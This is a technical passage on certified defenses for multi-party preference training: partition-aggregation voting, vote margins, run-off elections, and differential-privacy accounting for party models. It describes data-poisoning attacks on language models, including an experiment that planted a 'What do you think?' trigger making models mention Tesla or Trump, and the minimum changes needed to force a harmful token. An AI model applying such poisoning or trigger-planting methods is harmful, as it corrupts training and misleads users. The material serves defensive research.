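Blocks can overlap. In *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) split the training data into k·d small parts and train k·d models, each on d parts, so that each part is used to train d models. With k = 50 and d = 5, each of the 250 organisations could be one part. Each of the 250 models would then be trained on five organisations' data, and each organisation would affect five votes. Wang and colleagues assign images to parts by summing their pixel values, whereas the developer would assign preference data by party.

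Five votes out of 250 is the same share as one out of 50, but the worst case can be milder. A party that wants to overturn the leading answer gains nothing from a model that already votes for the runner-up. The most it can take off the margin is

d + (its models' votes for the leader) − (its models' votes for the runner-up)

If three of its five models back the leader and two back the runner-up, it can reduce the margin by at most 5 + 3 − 2 = 6 votes, not 10. On three image datasets, this more precise count let Wang and colleagues certify up to 3 to 5 percentage points more of their predictions as safe from tampering, with no loss of ordinary accuracy.

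The advantage applies to exact counts. If one party can change five votes, a noisy vote with a worst-case guarantee needs five times as much noise, 200 votes instead of 40. The winning margin is then no more likely to exceed the noise with 250 overlapping models than with 50 separate blocks.

A developer may also want some parties, such as a federation that represents thousands of members, to count for more. Individualized PATE can do this either by copying a contributor's data into several models or by multiplying a model's vote by a weight. The privacy loss grows with the square of the number of models or of the weight, so a party with a weight of 3 has nine times the privacy loss of a party with a weight of 1. Weighting suits data that different organisations hold, because it doesn't require copying one organisation's data into another's model.

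Mühl and colleagues designed these methods for people who want different amounts of privacy. With three groups whose privacy limits were ε = 1, 2 and 3, the methods labelled more than 1,300 handwritten digits before any group reached its limit. Standard PATE, which must apply the strictest limit to everyone, labelled 365. Using this scheme for preferences would be a mistake, because it gives more influence to parties that care less about privacy. The developer should set each party's weight according to whom it represents, then calculate how much privacy each party gets.

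### Finding leaks between parties

Keeping the training files apart is not enough if another part of the system uses everyone's data. A retraining test can expose this:

1. Fix the random seeds and the order of each party's data. Wang and colleagues do the same, because their guarantee requires training to be repeatable.
2. Run the whole system twice without changes and confirm that the votes match.
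3. Alter one party's data drastically, for instance by reversing every label.
4. Rerun everything, including the steps that learn features, choose settings and select questions.
5. Compare the votes before the aggregator adds noise. Only the altered party's vote should change, or its block's vote if it shares one.

Any other change means there is a leak. If no leak appears, that result covers only the alterations the developer tried, so it also helps to check which files each training run reads.

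**Shared features** are the most common way for one party's data to affect another party's model, because most methods for training when each party has little data depend on them. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) recommends many more shared parameters than personal ones, and suggests learning the personal ones locally. Even then, a party that shifts the shared parameters can shift every vote. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also scores answers using the preferences of similar users, so one person's data can enter another's score directly. The retraining test detects both problems, provided that the rerun includes the shared training.

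The remedy is to learn the features from people outside the system and freeze them before the parties' data arrive. Similarly, the data owners behind the language model FlexOlmo all start from the same public model. Eldagla and colleagues' results suggest this can work. A score learned from 140 users was about 3 percentage points more accurate than the public reward model when tested on 60 other users.

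**Settings tuned on pooled data** are easier to miss. Eldagla and colleagues chose their learning rate and penalties by accuracy on held-out comparisons from all users, which suited their purpose. The competing penalties differed by only about 0.001 in accuracy, or roughly nine comparisons out of 9,000. A typical user had about 45 of those comparisons, so one user who reversed some labels could have changed the settings for everyone. Ryan and colleagues used other users' data to tune the instructions for writing user profiles, though their most accurate prompt-only version on PRISM left out the profiles and used only the person's own examples. To test for this leak, the developer can alter one party's data, repeat the tuning and check that it selects the same settings. Choosing the settings on public data removes the problem.

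**Questions chosen by the parties** let a party influence the student without changing any other party's vote. PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, and their ratings determined which model answered next. Community Alignment annotators wrote every prompt after the first turn. These prompts do no harm when they train only the model of the person who wrote them, but if a developer reuses them as questions for the vote, that person helps decide what is voted on. To check for this influence, a developer can delete one party's data and see whether the list of questions and candidate answers stays exactly the same.

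The retraining test won't detect **one party registered twice**, because the software treats the two registrations as separate parties. With five registrations, an organisation could turn Q's 130–120 split into a tie and raise the losing answer's chance from 43% to 50%. The developer can look for registrations with near-identical data or models that almost always agree, then alter the whole suspected group at once and count how many votes move. But honest parties may also agree, and a careful cheat can vary its data, so the developer must rely mainly on identity checks. Where those checks are weak, the developer can allow for some cheating by adding more noise. The noise must be five times as large to give a party with five registrations the same guarantee as a party with one.

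## Voting without noise on preference data

A developer who worries about manipulation but not secrecy can leave out the noise and always release the answer with the most votes, even on a close question like Q. Doing so gives up the privacy guarantee, and one party can still decide a nearly tied vote. In return, the developer can tell from each vote count how many parties would have to change their data to change that answer.

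### Reading a guarantee off the margin

Levine and Feizi (2020) designed this kind of vote in *Deep Partition Aggregation* to defend against data poisoning, or tampering with training data to change a model's behaviour. They sort images into separate partitions, train one model on each and release the most common answer. Each image's partition depends only on the image itself and the training is exactly repeatable, so tampering with one partition cannot affect the models trained on the others.

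The guarantee follows from simple arithmetic. A model that switches from the winner to the runner-up reduces the margin by two, and no other switch reduces it by more. After changes to k models, a margin of m votes is still at least m − 2k, so the winner keeps its lead if

m ≥ 2k + 1

This holds for up to 104 parties on question P, where the margin is 210, and for up to four on question Q, where the margin is 10. A fifth party on question Q could force a tie at 125 votes each. Levine and Feizi break ties by a fixed order of the answers, so the leader would still win if it came first in that order.

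Levine and Feizi count changed images, but their theorem, like PATE's guarantee, also covers a party that replaces all its data, as long as that data trains only one model. Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, point out that a limit on the number of bad examples does not cover this threat. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, tighten the guarantee by calculating how many changed labels it would take to flip each model's vote, instead of assuming that one is enough. On one image dataset, 10 partitions then withstood up to 26.5% more changed labels, at the median, than 1,000 partitions did under the original method. This tighter guarantee helps when a few bad labels are scattered through honest data, but a dishonest party can change all of its labels.

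The theorem holds even if some of the data were dishonest. If up to four of the parties behind Q's 130–120 count misreported, their honest data would have produced the same winner. But the limit of four applies to models, so a single organisation that has registered five times can break the guarantee.

A smaller margin weakens the protection. If party models are right only 65% of the time, the average margin on P falls to 63, and the vote is protected against 31 parties instead of 104. With 50 blocks of five organisations, all voting for the leader, the result is safe against changes to 24 blocks. This may protect against only 24 dishonest parties, since each could be in a different block. The number of changes a vote can withstand is always less than half the number of models, unless ties favour the leader.

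Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, conjecture that if even the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to answer accurately, no method trained on N examples can tolerate more than about N/n bad ones, up to a constant factor. They prove this for several simple tasks. With 250 parties supplying 500 comparisons each, and 500 needed to train a good model, N/n is 250. This is the same order of magnitude as the 124 changes that a unanimous vote withstands, so the conjecture would mean that no defence can do much better than the vote. However, it concerns tasks on which all the clean data point to one right answer, and parties with opposed preferences don't supply data like that.

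### What a safe margin does to incentives

When the vote on Q is 130 to 120, no group of up to four parties can gain on Q by misreporting together, because they cannot change the answer. *How Many Vote Operations Are Needed to Manipulate A Voting System?* (2012) defines a closely related quantity, the *margin of victory*, as the smallest number of votes that must change to change the winner. For Q it is five or six, depending on how ties break.

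This guarantee is much weaker than strategyproofness because it applies only to the vote count that actually occurs, and the parties submit their data before anyone knows the counts. A party that expects close votes on some questions still has a reason to submit its data strategically.

Wide margins can even make lying less risky. One model casts all of a party's votes, and a model trained on a few dozen comparisons will get some of them wrong. An organisation might exaggerate its dislike of long answers to make sure its model votes for the short answer on a question it expects to be close. The exaggeration may also turn the model's vote on P against the organisation's wishes, but this does the organisation no harm, because the margin on P is too wide for one vote to change the outcome. If one vote then decides the close question, the organisation gains from lying, though adding noise would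 limit that gain.

### Why text is harder

So far the models have voted on answers that somebody else wrote. They could also write an answer together by voting on one *token* at a time, the word or piece of a word that a language model produces at each step. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) works out what an exact vote can guarantee in that case.

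Each token depends on the ones before it, so a guarantee for the tenth token assumes that the first nine stay the same. If an attacker changes the third, the models continue from a different text and the old counts no longer apply. A stretch of text is therefore only as safe as its weakest token. If 20 models produce margins of 18, 12, 14 and 4 on four successive tokens, the individual guarantees cover 8, 5, 6 and 1 changed models. The first three tokens together are safe against five changed models, but all four are safe against only one.

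Votes on tokens can also scatter, because a language model chooses from a vocabulary of roughly 50,000. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) uses the votes that plurality voting wastes on minor candidates. Each model first votes for the candidate it scores highest. The two candidates with the most votes go to a second round, where every model votes for whichever of the two it scores higher.

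Suppose 20 models vote on the first word of a reply, with 9 votes for "I", 5 for "Sorry", 4 for "That", 2 for "No" and none for "Sure". "I" leads by 4 votes, so in a plain vote its win is safe against only one changed model. If the six models that chose "That" or "No" score "I" above "Sorry", a run-off between those two words ends 15 to 5, and an attacker would need to change five models to force a tie in the run-off.

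The attacker has two other routes, however. One is to eliminate "I" in the first round by moving one of its votes to "Sorry" and two to "That", which would leave all three words tied on six. The other is to lift "That" past "Sorry" into the run-off and have it beat "I" there, which would take at least four changes if "I" leads "That" by 14 to 6. Rezaei and colleagues base their guarantee on the route that needs the fewest changes, so in this example the run-off protects against two changed models instead of one. With only two candidates, a run-off adds nothing because every model has already chosen between them.

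### Ruling out one harmful answer

Ghitu and Wicker distinguish two guarantees a developer might want. *Stability* means that no token changes, while *validity* means that an attacker cannot produce a particular harmful output. For advice on cleaning a kitchen counter, stability rules out a harmless change, such as opening with "To" instead of "You", as well as a dangerous one, such as recommending a mix of bleach and ammonia.

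Their algorithm for validity, Targeted Partition Aggregation, finds how many models an attacker must change to make a chosen target token win. The cheapest attack repeatedly takes a vote from whichever token is leading and gives it to the target. With "Sure" as the target, the count from the example changes like this:

| Changed models | "I" | "Sorry" | "That" | "No" | "Sure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
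| 0 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |

Only the fifth change brings "Sure" level with the leader. Four changed models therefore cannot make "Sure" win, although two could be enough to stop "I" from winning. In general, if the target starts with v_t votes and each other token i has v_i, the attacker needs at least the smallest r for which

Σ max(0, v_i − (v_t + r)) ≤ r

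The left side counts the votes the attacker would have to remove from tokens still ahead of the target. In the example, this count is 6 when r is 4, which is too many, and 4 when r is 5.

The paper's printed formula starts its running total from the votes the target already has, so it overstates the number of changes needed whenever the target has any votes. If the code does the same, the paper's validity results are somewhat too high.

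Voting on every token is slow, because all the models must wait for each result before they continue. Ghitu and Wicker therefore also let each model write a short phrase, and they count identical phrases as votes for the same candidate. Phrases of five tokens cut the computation for validity to about a fifth and gave similar guarantees. Longer phrases are more likely to differ in wording even when they have the same meaning, which splits the vote.

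Narang and colleagues met this problem in an experiment with two models, each trained on a different data source. Both models learned to end every reply with a joke, but each also learned a different unwanted opening word. A rule that accepted a whole answer only when the models agreed on it closely enough refused every request. A token-level rule, which scored each token by the lower of the two models' probabilities, kept the jokes and removed the opening words. When one source labelled its jokes "Joke:" and the other "Humor:", the token-level rule also removed the label in 123 of 128 replies. Matching continuations by meaning before combining the probabilities restored a label in 111 of 128 replies.

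Narang and colleagues also tried a quorum, which scores a token by the q-th highest of the probabilities the models give it. With a quorum of three out of four models, 1 of 80 medical answers was bad with one harmful source, 13 with two, and 36 with three. Two harmful sources could not meet the quorum alone but still increased the number of bad answers, so a quorum on probabilities cannot replace a proven margin.

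### The test on preference data

Ghitu and Wicker tested their guarantees on HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which people compared answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. They split it into 20 shards and trained a separate copy of a language model on each, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), one of the methods that skip the reward model. They did this for three small models, of roughly 1, 2 and 4 billion parameters. For each model, the 20 copies then voted on every token.

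They calculated stability for the plain vote, for run-off elections, and for the plain vote with a *collective* guarantee. For the collective guarantee, they calculated how many prompts in a batch of 100 the same k changes could affect at once. The same calculation would suit a system built from party models, since each party's one model votes on every question.

The table's first two columns of figures show the share of prompts on which k changes could not alter the first token. The last two show the average number of opening tokens that k changes could not alter.

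| Model | Rule | First token, k = 1 | First token, k = 9 | Safe length, k = 1 | Safe length, k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Plain vote | 94.6% | 45.5% | 6.1 | 0.5 |
| OLMo-1B | Run-off | 100% | 62.0% | 8.1 | 0.8 |
| OLMo-1B | Collective | 95.1% | 46.3% | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| Gemma2-2B | Plain vote | 86.3% | 9.6% | 5.8 | 0.3 |
| Gemma2-2B | Run-off | 100% | 42.4% | 8.3 | 0.8 |
| Gemma2-2B | Collective | 88.4% | 9.4% | 7.0 | 0.3 |
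| Qwen1.5-4B | Plain vote | 91.8% | 22.5% | 6.3 | 0.5 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | Run-off | 100% | 53.9% | 8.0 | 1.3 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | Collective | 93.0% | 22.1% | 7.5 | 0.4 |

For the plain vote, k = 9 requires a margin of 19, which 20 models can reach only if they all agree. The k = 9 figures are therefore the share of prompts on which all 20 copies chose the same first token, ranging from about one in ten for Gemma to nearly half for OLMo. Run-offs did best throughout, but they protected only about eight tokens, or perhaps six English words, against a change to a single model.

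Validity guarantees extended further. Ghitu and Wicker used the dataset's helpful but potentially unsafe answers as targets. At k = 1, no attack could force the target's first token for almost every prompt, and the safe length averaged 20 to 25 tokens. At k = 9, the first token was safe for 26% to 55% of prompts, and the safe length fell to 8 or 9 tokens, though it stayed above 21 tokens with the collective calculation. These guarantees cover only the target's exact wording, and a paraphrase could do just as much harm.

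The paper doesn't report how well the 20-model ensembles learned the preferences in the data, which makes the stability figures hard to interpret. Twenty copies of the starting model with no further training would be perfectly stable and agree every time if they always chose their most likely token, and each model in these ensembles was trained for only 250 steps. In the phrase-level tests, later phrases were safer than earlier ones. Ghitu and Wicker attribute this to the models falling back on stock refusals, an effect they think is stronger with small shards. Some of the measured agreement may therefore come from the shared starting model, which can also create false consensus among party models.

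They also ran an attack, altering about 10% of the preference comparisons so that a trained model would bring up Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration whenever a prompt ended with "What do you think?" In the worst case, OLMo-1B with Tesla, the attack succeeded 48.9% of the time against a single model trained on all the data and 5.7% of the time against the ensemble. The ensemble did better than the single model in all 24 cases.

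The theorem may not explain this improvement. If the altered comparisons were spread across the whole dataset, they reached every shard, and the margin guarantees nothing when an attacker has tampered with the data for all 20 models. The single model also had 5,000 training steps to learn from the altered comparisons, against 250 for each member of the ensemble. The test does not show what happens when two parties out of 20 corrupt all their data and the other 18 are honest, which is the case that matters most for a shared system.

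### Five hundred models and one tool call

The largest test used demonstrations instead of preferences. Ghitu and Wicker took 50,000 examples of an AI agent choosing among 150 external tools, split them into 500 shards of 100 examples, and trained a 1-billion-parameter model on each. The ensemble picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the same model without this training. For the median test case, an attacker would have to alter at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the agent call a different valid tool. That is close to the maximum possible with 500 models, so nearly all of them agreed on a typical request. The guarantee applies equally when the ensemble picks the wrong tool.

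Running the 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds for one response, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Running them in parallel on enough processors could cut the time to 0.3 seconds, but the developer would still have to pay for 500 models' work on every request. Training only the last three layers of each model made the ensemble about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median guarantee fell to 163 examples. At the original speed, the 250 organisations' models would take about 75 seconds on one processor.

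Training a student removes this drawback, as in PATE. Narang and colleagues trained a single student on replies that their source models had written jointly. The student ended 301 of 320 replies with a joke, compared with 305 for the source models voting together, and never used either source's opening word.

The margin guarantee carries over to a student in a weaker form. If training is exactly repeatable, k parties cannot change the student if they cannot change any of its training labels. The question with the smallest margin therefore sets the guarantee for the whole student, and including one question like Q limits it to four parties. Dropping close questions helps only partly, because the votes also determine which questions are dropped. If the developer drops every question with a margin below 20, one party that switches its vote on a question with a margin of exactly 20 removes that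 question from the training set and so changes the student. The developer would have to check that no question's margin is near the cut-off.

### Shards are not parties

In both tests, the shards were parts of one dataset. Every shard of HH-RLHF came from the same pool of annotators, so the models trained on them had no systematic source of disagreement. Preferences from parties with opposed views would introduce one, and the vote margins could then be much smaller.

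Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, report the average share of annotators in the majority for three datasets where several annotators judged each pair of answers. It was 84% for summaries of Reddit posts, 74% for HelpSteer2 and 63% for MultiPref. The last two are general collections of judgments on AI answers. If 250 perfectly accurate party models split 84% to 16%, the margin would be 170 votes, enough to protect against 84 parties. A split of 63% to 37% would give a margin of 65 votes and protect against 32 parties.

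The real splits may be even closer. MultiPref has about four annotators for each pair, and four people choosing at random would produce an average majority of 69%, so a figure of 63% is little evidence of any majority in the wider population. But the researchers chose these datasets partly because their annotators disagreed, so other questions may be less divisive.

The Community Alignment dataset would allow a more direct test. It includes more than 2,500 sets of answers that were each judged by at least ten people, according to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. A researcher could train a separate model on each annotator's other choices, let the models vote on the shared sets, and compare their vote margins with the annotators' own.

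## Working out the privacy guarantee

When the aggregator adds noise to the vote, a developer can calculate the privacy guarantee from the size of the noise, the number of answers released and the chosen δ.

### From one answer to a thousand

When one party's model switches its vote, one count falls by one and another rises by one. With Laplace noise of scale 1/γ on each count, each change alters the probability of any noisy value by a factor of at most e^γ, and the two factors multiply to at most e^(2γ). The winner depends only on the noisy counts, so it cannot reveal more than they do. Each answer therefore has ε = 2γ, which is 0.1 for the γ of 0.05 used for images.

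That is a strong guarantee. An observer who is evenly torn over which of two datasets a party supplied can become at most 52.5% sure after seeing one answer. But a student needs many answers, and each one adds to the loss. Simple addition gives an ε of 10 for 100 answers and 100 for 1,000. In their 2017 paper, Papernot and colleagues give a tighter formula for T answers, which allows for a small δ:

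ε = 4Tγ² + 2γ·√(2T·ln(1/δ))

The second term grows only with the square root of T because some answers point to one dataset and some to the other, so the evidence partly cancels. For 100 answers, with δ = 10⁻⁵, the formula gives ε = 1.0 + 4.8 = 5.8, which would let the undecided observer become 99.7% sure. For 1,000 answers, with δ = 10⁻⁶, it gives about 26, which is too large to be a useful guarantee.

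### Rényi accounting

For Gaussian noise, Papernot and colleagues use *Rényi differential privacy*, which measures the same kind of change in a way that is easier to add up. For an order λ greater than 1, the cost of replacing dataset D with D′ is

1/(λ − 1) · ln E[ (Pr[M(D) = x] / Pr[M(D′) = x])^(λ−1) ]

where x is an output drawn from M(D). Ordinary differential privacy with δ = 0 limits the largest ratio between the two probabilities. The Rényi version limits an average of the ratios, and a higher λ gives more weight to the rare outputs with large ratios.

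This accounting is convenient because privacy losses at the same order λ add up, and a total loss of R at order λ guarantees ordinary (ε, δ)-differential privacy with ε = R + ln(1/δ)/(λ − 1).

Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ costs λ/(2σ²) when one count moves by one vote. A switched vote moves two counts, so each answer costs λ/σ², and for T answers

ε = Tλ/σ² + ln(1/δ)/(λ − 1)

The developer can choose whichever λ makes this smallest, which gives

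ε = T/σ² + (2/σ)·√(T·ln(1/δ))

For the 250 organisations, with σ = 40 and δ = 10⁻⁵, ε is 1.76 for 100 answers and 6.0 for 1,000. By the 2017 formula, Laplace noise with the same standard deviation would give an ε of 3.9 for 100 answers.

The number of parties doesn't appear in the formula, but it determines how much noise the vote can tolerate. If 2,500 organisations split in the same proportions, the developer can use ten times the noise with the same chance of releasing the wrong answer, and ε for 100 answers falls to 0.17. Duplicate registrations weaken the guarantee, because an organisation that secretly registers five times can move five votes. This multiplies the privacy-loss term for each answer by 25 and raises the organisation's ε from 1.76 to about 10.

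### Why lopsided votes cost so little

The privacy loss of λ/σ² is calculated for the worst possible split of votes. On question P, where the organisations split 230 to 20, the leading answer wins about 9,999 times in 10,000 whichever way any one organisation votes, so an observer who sees it win learns almost nothing about that organisation.

Papernot and colleagues turn this into a *data-dependent* cost. Let q be the chance that the leading answer loses, which the erfc formula supplies, and let s = √ln(1/q). With the settings they recommend, their bound on the cost of one answer simplifies to

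1/(λ − 1) · ln[ (1 − q)·A^(λ−1) + q·B^(λ−1) ]

A = (1 − q) / (1 − (q·e^(s/σ))^(1 − 1/(σs)))

B = e^(2s/σ + 1/σ²)

The A term covers the likely winner, whose probability one party can barely change. The B term covers the other answers, whose probabilities can change by a larger factor but which win only a fraction q of the time. The bound holds when q is small enough and λ is at most σs + 1. The developer uses the smaller of this bound and λ/σ².

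At λ = 15, the close question Q adds the full 0.0094 to the privacy loss, while P adds about 0.00007, or 130 times less. The table shows the effect on the total. Its last column gives the highest certainty the undecided observer could reach, ignoring δ, which is 10⁻⁵ except in the second row.

| Answers released | Noise | ε | Observer's certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, worst case | Laplace, γ = 0.05 | 5.8 | 99.7% |
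| 1,000, worst case | Laplace, γ = 0.05 | 26 | almost 100% |
| 1,000, worst case | Gaussian, σ = 40 | 6.0 | 99.8% |
| 100, worst case | Gaussian, σ = 40 | 1.76 | 85% |
| 50 like P and 50 like Q | Gaussian, σ = 40 | 1.24 | 78% |
| 100 like P | Gaussian, σ = 40 | 0.39 | 60% |

In the mixed case, the 50 answers like Q account for nearly all of the loss. On their own they would give an ε of 1.23.

On images, where the models mostly agreed, the reductions in ε were large. In the 2017 paper, data-dependent analysis reduced ε from 5.8 to 2.04 for handwritten digits and from about 26 to 8.19 for house numbers. In the 2018 paper's two runs on the 150 printed symbols of the Glyph dataset, the new analysis reduced ε from 8.42 under standard composition to 2.03 in the first run, and from 10.14 to 0.84 in the second. The paper's text describes both results as below 1, but its tables show only the second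 below 1.

Preference data may get a smaller reduction in privacy loss. With σ = 40 and λ = 15, the reduction starts only when the margin passes roughly 100 votes. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues reported average majorities for three preference datasets. With 250 accurate party models, those majorities would give margins of 170, 120 and 65 votes. If every question had the average split, the reductions would be about 93%, 42% and zero. Inaccurate party models can also eliminate the reduction. If errors lower the margin on P from 210 votes to 63, P incurs as much privacy loss as Q.

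### Publishing ε

A data-dependent ε reveals information about the private votes. A high value means that some of the votes must have been close, and a change in one party's data can alter it. The developer therefore has to add noise to ε before publishing it. Ordinary noise would have to be large, because one party's model votes on every question and could change the privacy loss for all of them. Papernot and colleagues instead scale the noise to the smooth sensitivity of the total privacy loss.

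In Papernot and colleagues' example with handwritten digits, a student submits 640 images to the Confident aggregator, which answers an expected 283 of them. The Rényi privacy loss is 1.18 at λ = 14, which they convert to an ε of 2.00. Blurring adds 0.52 to ε, so the published figure is 2.52 plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.385. For the second Glyph run, the figure rises from 0.84 to 1.00, with an error of 0.081. They warn that these results are somewhat optimistic, because they chose some of the settings with full access to the private data. In the 2017 paper, they left out the blurring and reported the raw values.

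A developer can avoid this step by publishing the worst-case figure, which depends only on public settings. In the digit example, each threshold check adds at most λ/(2σ1²) to the privacy loss, because one party can move the highest count by only one vote. For a run capped in advance at 640 checks and 283 answers, the worst-case ε is 3.16, not much higher than the blurred 2.52. The gap would be smaller on more divided questions.

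### Who learns what

The guarantee limits what anyone can learn about a party from the released answers or the student, however many questions users ask it.

The operator who runs the vote has no such limit. They hold the party models, so they can see every exact count and query any party's model in private. A model that predicts an organisation's choices well is a fairly complete record of its preferences, so the parties must trust the operator at least as much as they would trust someone with a copy of their data. *In Differential Privacy, There is Truth* (Wang, Schuster and colleagues, 2022) mentions versions of PATE that replace the central aggregator with a cryptographic protocol run by several participants.

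Differential privacy also does not hide what the parties have in common. If the student's behaviour shows that nearly all 250 organisations prefer short answers, an outsider can guess that any particular one does. The outsider would have made the same guess even if that organisation had stayed out.

### Asking the same question twice

Fresh noise on every vote creates another leak. If someone can put the same question to the aggregator many times, the answers will vary, and how often each one appears depends on the votes. Wang and colleagues used this to reconstruct the secret vote counts of the 250-model image ensembles. They stayed within privacy limits of ε = 1.97 for handwritten digits and 4.96 for house numbers, yet miscounted 11% and 5% of the votes on average.

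More noise made the reconstruction more accurate. Without noise, the same answer wins every time, so the observer learns only which one leads. As noise increases, less popular answers win more often, and the observer can infer how much support they have from their frequencies.

Revealing the count does not break the formal guarantee, because the guarantee limits what an observer can learn about one party's data and the count describes all the parties together. The usual privacy accounting may not stop the repeated questions either, because it can assign them little privacy loss.

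Vote counts can still be sensitive. Wang and colleagues trained 250 models to predict people's incomes from census data, with the education columns removed. The models disagreed more about people with PhDs, who made up half of a sample but 75% of the people the researchers flagged for low agreement. With preference data, the vote counts would show how divided the parties are on a question. A party that learned which votes were close would also know where a false report might help it in a later round of training.

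If a developer trains a student and then shuts down the vote, outsiders can't repeat a question, provided that the student's training questions and labels don't repeat votes either. If the vote stays open as a service, the aggregator can store its first answer to each question and return it whenever the question is repeated. Wang and colleagues point out that slightly altered questions can get past this defence, and that the aggregator can't use it when the system keeps the questions secret.

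### Adding noise to the training instead

The main alternative to a noisy vote is to train one model on everyone's comparisons and add noise to the labels or the gradients. Most of these methods from 2025 and 2026 protect a single comparison or part of one.

The simplest method flips some labels at random before training. It keeps each true label with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1), which is 73% at ε = 1. People who don't trust the operator can flip their own labels before sending them, but the operator then relies on them to follow the procedure. In *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025) compare tampering before and after the random flips. They find that tampering afterwards is harder to withstand for linear models, and an experiment with a small language model gave the same result. A dishonest party would therefore do better to skip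 the flips and send its false labels directly.

Random flips also bias the training. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, remove this bias with a method called PrivDPO. In ordinary direct preference optimisation, each comparison pushes the model towards the preferred answer with a strength ψ between 0 and 1. The push is strongest when the model currently leans the other way. Reversing the label changes the strength from ψ to ψ − 1, where a negative number means a push towards the other answer. Everything else about the push depends only on the prompt and the answers, which PrivDPO treats as public. It therefore has just one number to hide, and replaces ψ with

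ψ + c, with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1)

ψ − 1 − c, otherwise

where c = 1/(e^ε − 1). A reversed label would produce the same two values with their probabilities swapped, so neither value reveals the label for certain. The average is still ψ, so over many comparisons the errors tend to cancel.

Jiang and colleagues tested PrivDPO on HH-RLHF, the dataset of judgments on helpfulness and harmlessness. They measured how often training raised the probability of the preferred answer more than that of the rejected one, relative to the starting model. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the figure was 64.8% without privacy, 63.6% at ε = 1 and 59.4% at ε = 0.5. The standard method of capping each example's gradient and adding noise reached only 55%, even with the much weaker guarantee of ε = 16. The two methods aren't fully comparable, because the standard one protects the prompt and the answers as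 well as the label.

*Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* also protects the whole comparison, because a prompt can reveal as much as a choice. It gives the example of a software engineer whose prompt includes their age, region and Parkinson's diagnosis. The method adds noise only while training the reward model. In the language-model tests, the original model writes several answers and the private reward model ranks them, which uses no more of the privacy budget. Adding noise to the language model could make its answers worse than before training. On HH-RLHF, with a 2-billion-parameter model, this method outperformed earlier private methods at every privacy level tested.

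Some raters may not trust the operator with their data. *Rank-Aware Differentially Private Release of Listwise Preferences for LLM Alignment* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) protects them by adding the noise on the rater's own device. The rater ranks several answers, and the device sends only a randomised list of which ones belong in the top group. Most of the errors fall on answers near the cut-off, where a mistake does least harm. The guarantee covers the position of one answer in one ranking.

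| Method | What ε covers | Where the noise goes | Must the parties trust the operator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy vote, one model per party | Everything one party submits | Vote counts | Yes |
| Decoupled reward modelling | One comparison, including its text | Reward-model training | Yes |
| PrivDPO | The label on one comparison | Strength of each training push | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues | One answer's position in one ranking | The rater's device | No |

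An ε of 1 therefore means different things in different rows. If PrivDPO gives each label an ε of 1, a party with 19 comparisons, the median in the PRISM dataset, has a total ε of 19. Matching the noisy vote's total of 1.76 would require an ε of about 0.09 per label. PrivDPO would then push the model in the right direction only 52% of the time, and each push would be at least ten times the usual maximum strength. The noisy vote gives a party the same ε whether it supplies 19 comparisons or 10,000.

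PrivDPO suits a system with many thousands of contributors who each label one public comparison, because the label is then each contributor's only private information. It also avoids training hundreds of separate models. Jiang and colleagues don't protect a user's whole contribution, which they leave to future work. They describe one earlier method that applies PATE to preferences, but it also protects only individual labels and uses some of the training data without any privacy protection.

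## Working out how much a party can gain by misreporting

McSherry and Talwar showed that differential privacy limits how much a party can gain by misreporting, as well as how much privacy it can lose. The proof is short and gives the limit on gain in terms of the system's ε.

### From privacy to honesty

Suppose a party rates every possible outcome from 0 to 1. Let *honest* be the average rating it can expect if it submits its real preferences, and let *lying* be the average if it submits something else, with everyone else's data unchanged. Both averages use the party's true ratings. If δ = 0, the lie multiplies the probability of each outcome by at most e^ε, so it can't multiply the average by more than that:

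lying ≤ e^ε · honest

lying − honest ≤ (e^ε − 1) · honest ≤ e^ε − 1 ≤ 2ε

The last step holds for ε up to 1, and a positive δ adds at most δ to the gain. A system with ε = 0.1 is therefore approximately strategyproof, and a party can gain at most 0.2 by misreporting, or 20% of the distance between its worst and best outcomes. The proof holds whatever the party wants and whatever the other parties submit.

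At ε = 0.5, however, 2ε covers the whole scale and rules out nothing. The bound is loose because it treats a party as if it could start near the top of the scale and still gain a lot. The same reasoning applies to the party's shortfall from a perfect outcome, which gives a second condition:

1 − honest ≤ e^ε · (1 − lying)

Together, the two conditions allow the largest gain when the honest average is 1/(e^ε + 1), and that gain is

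(e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1)

On a scale from 0 to 1, a party can gain no more by lying than its influence. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) proves a limit on that influence, which *Minimax optimal differentially private synthetic data for smooth queries* (2026) writes as tanh(ε/2). When δ is positive, the 2026 paper adds 2δ/(e^ε + 1), a term that is negligible at δ = 10⁻⁵.

| ε | Where this value arose | Most a party could gain |
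|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | One answer, Laplace noise with γ = 0.05 | 5% |
| 1.00 | Printed symbols, second run, after blurring | 46% |
| 1.76 | 100 answers, Gaussian noise with σ = 40 | 71% |
| 1.97 | Handwritten digits | 76% |
| 4.96 | House numbers | 99% |

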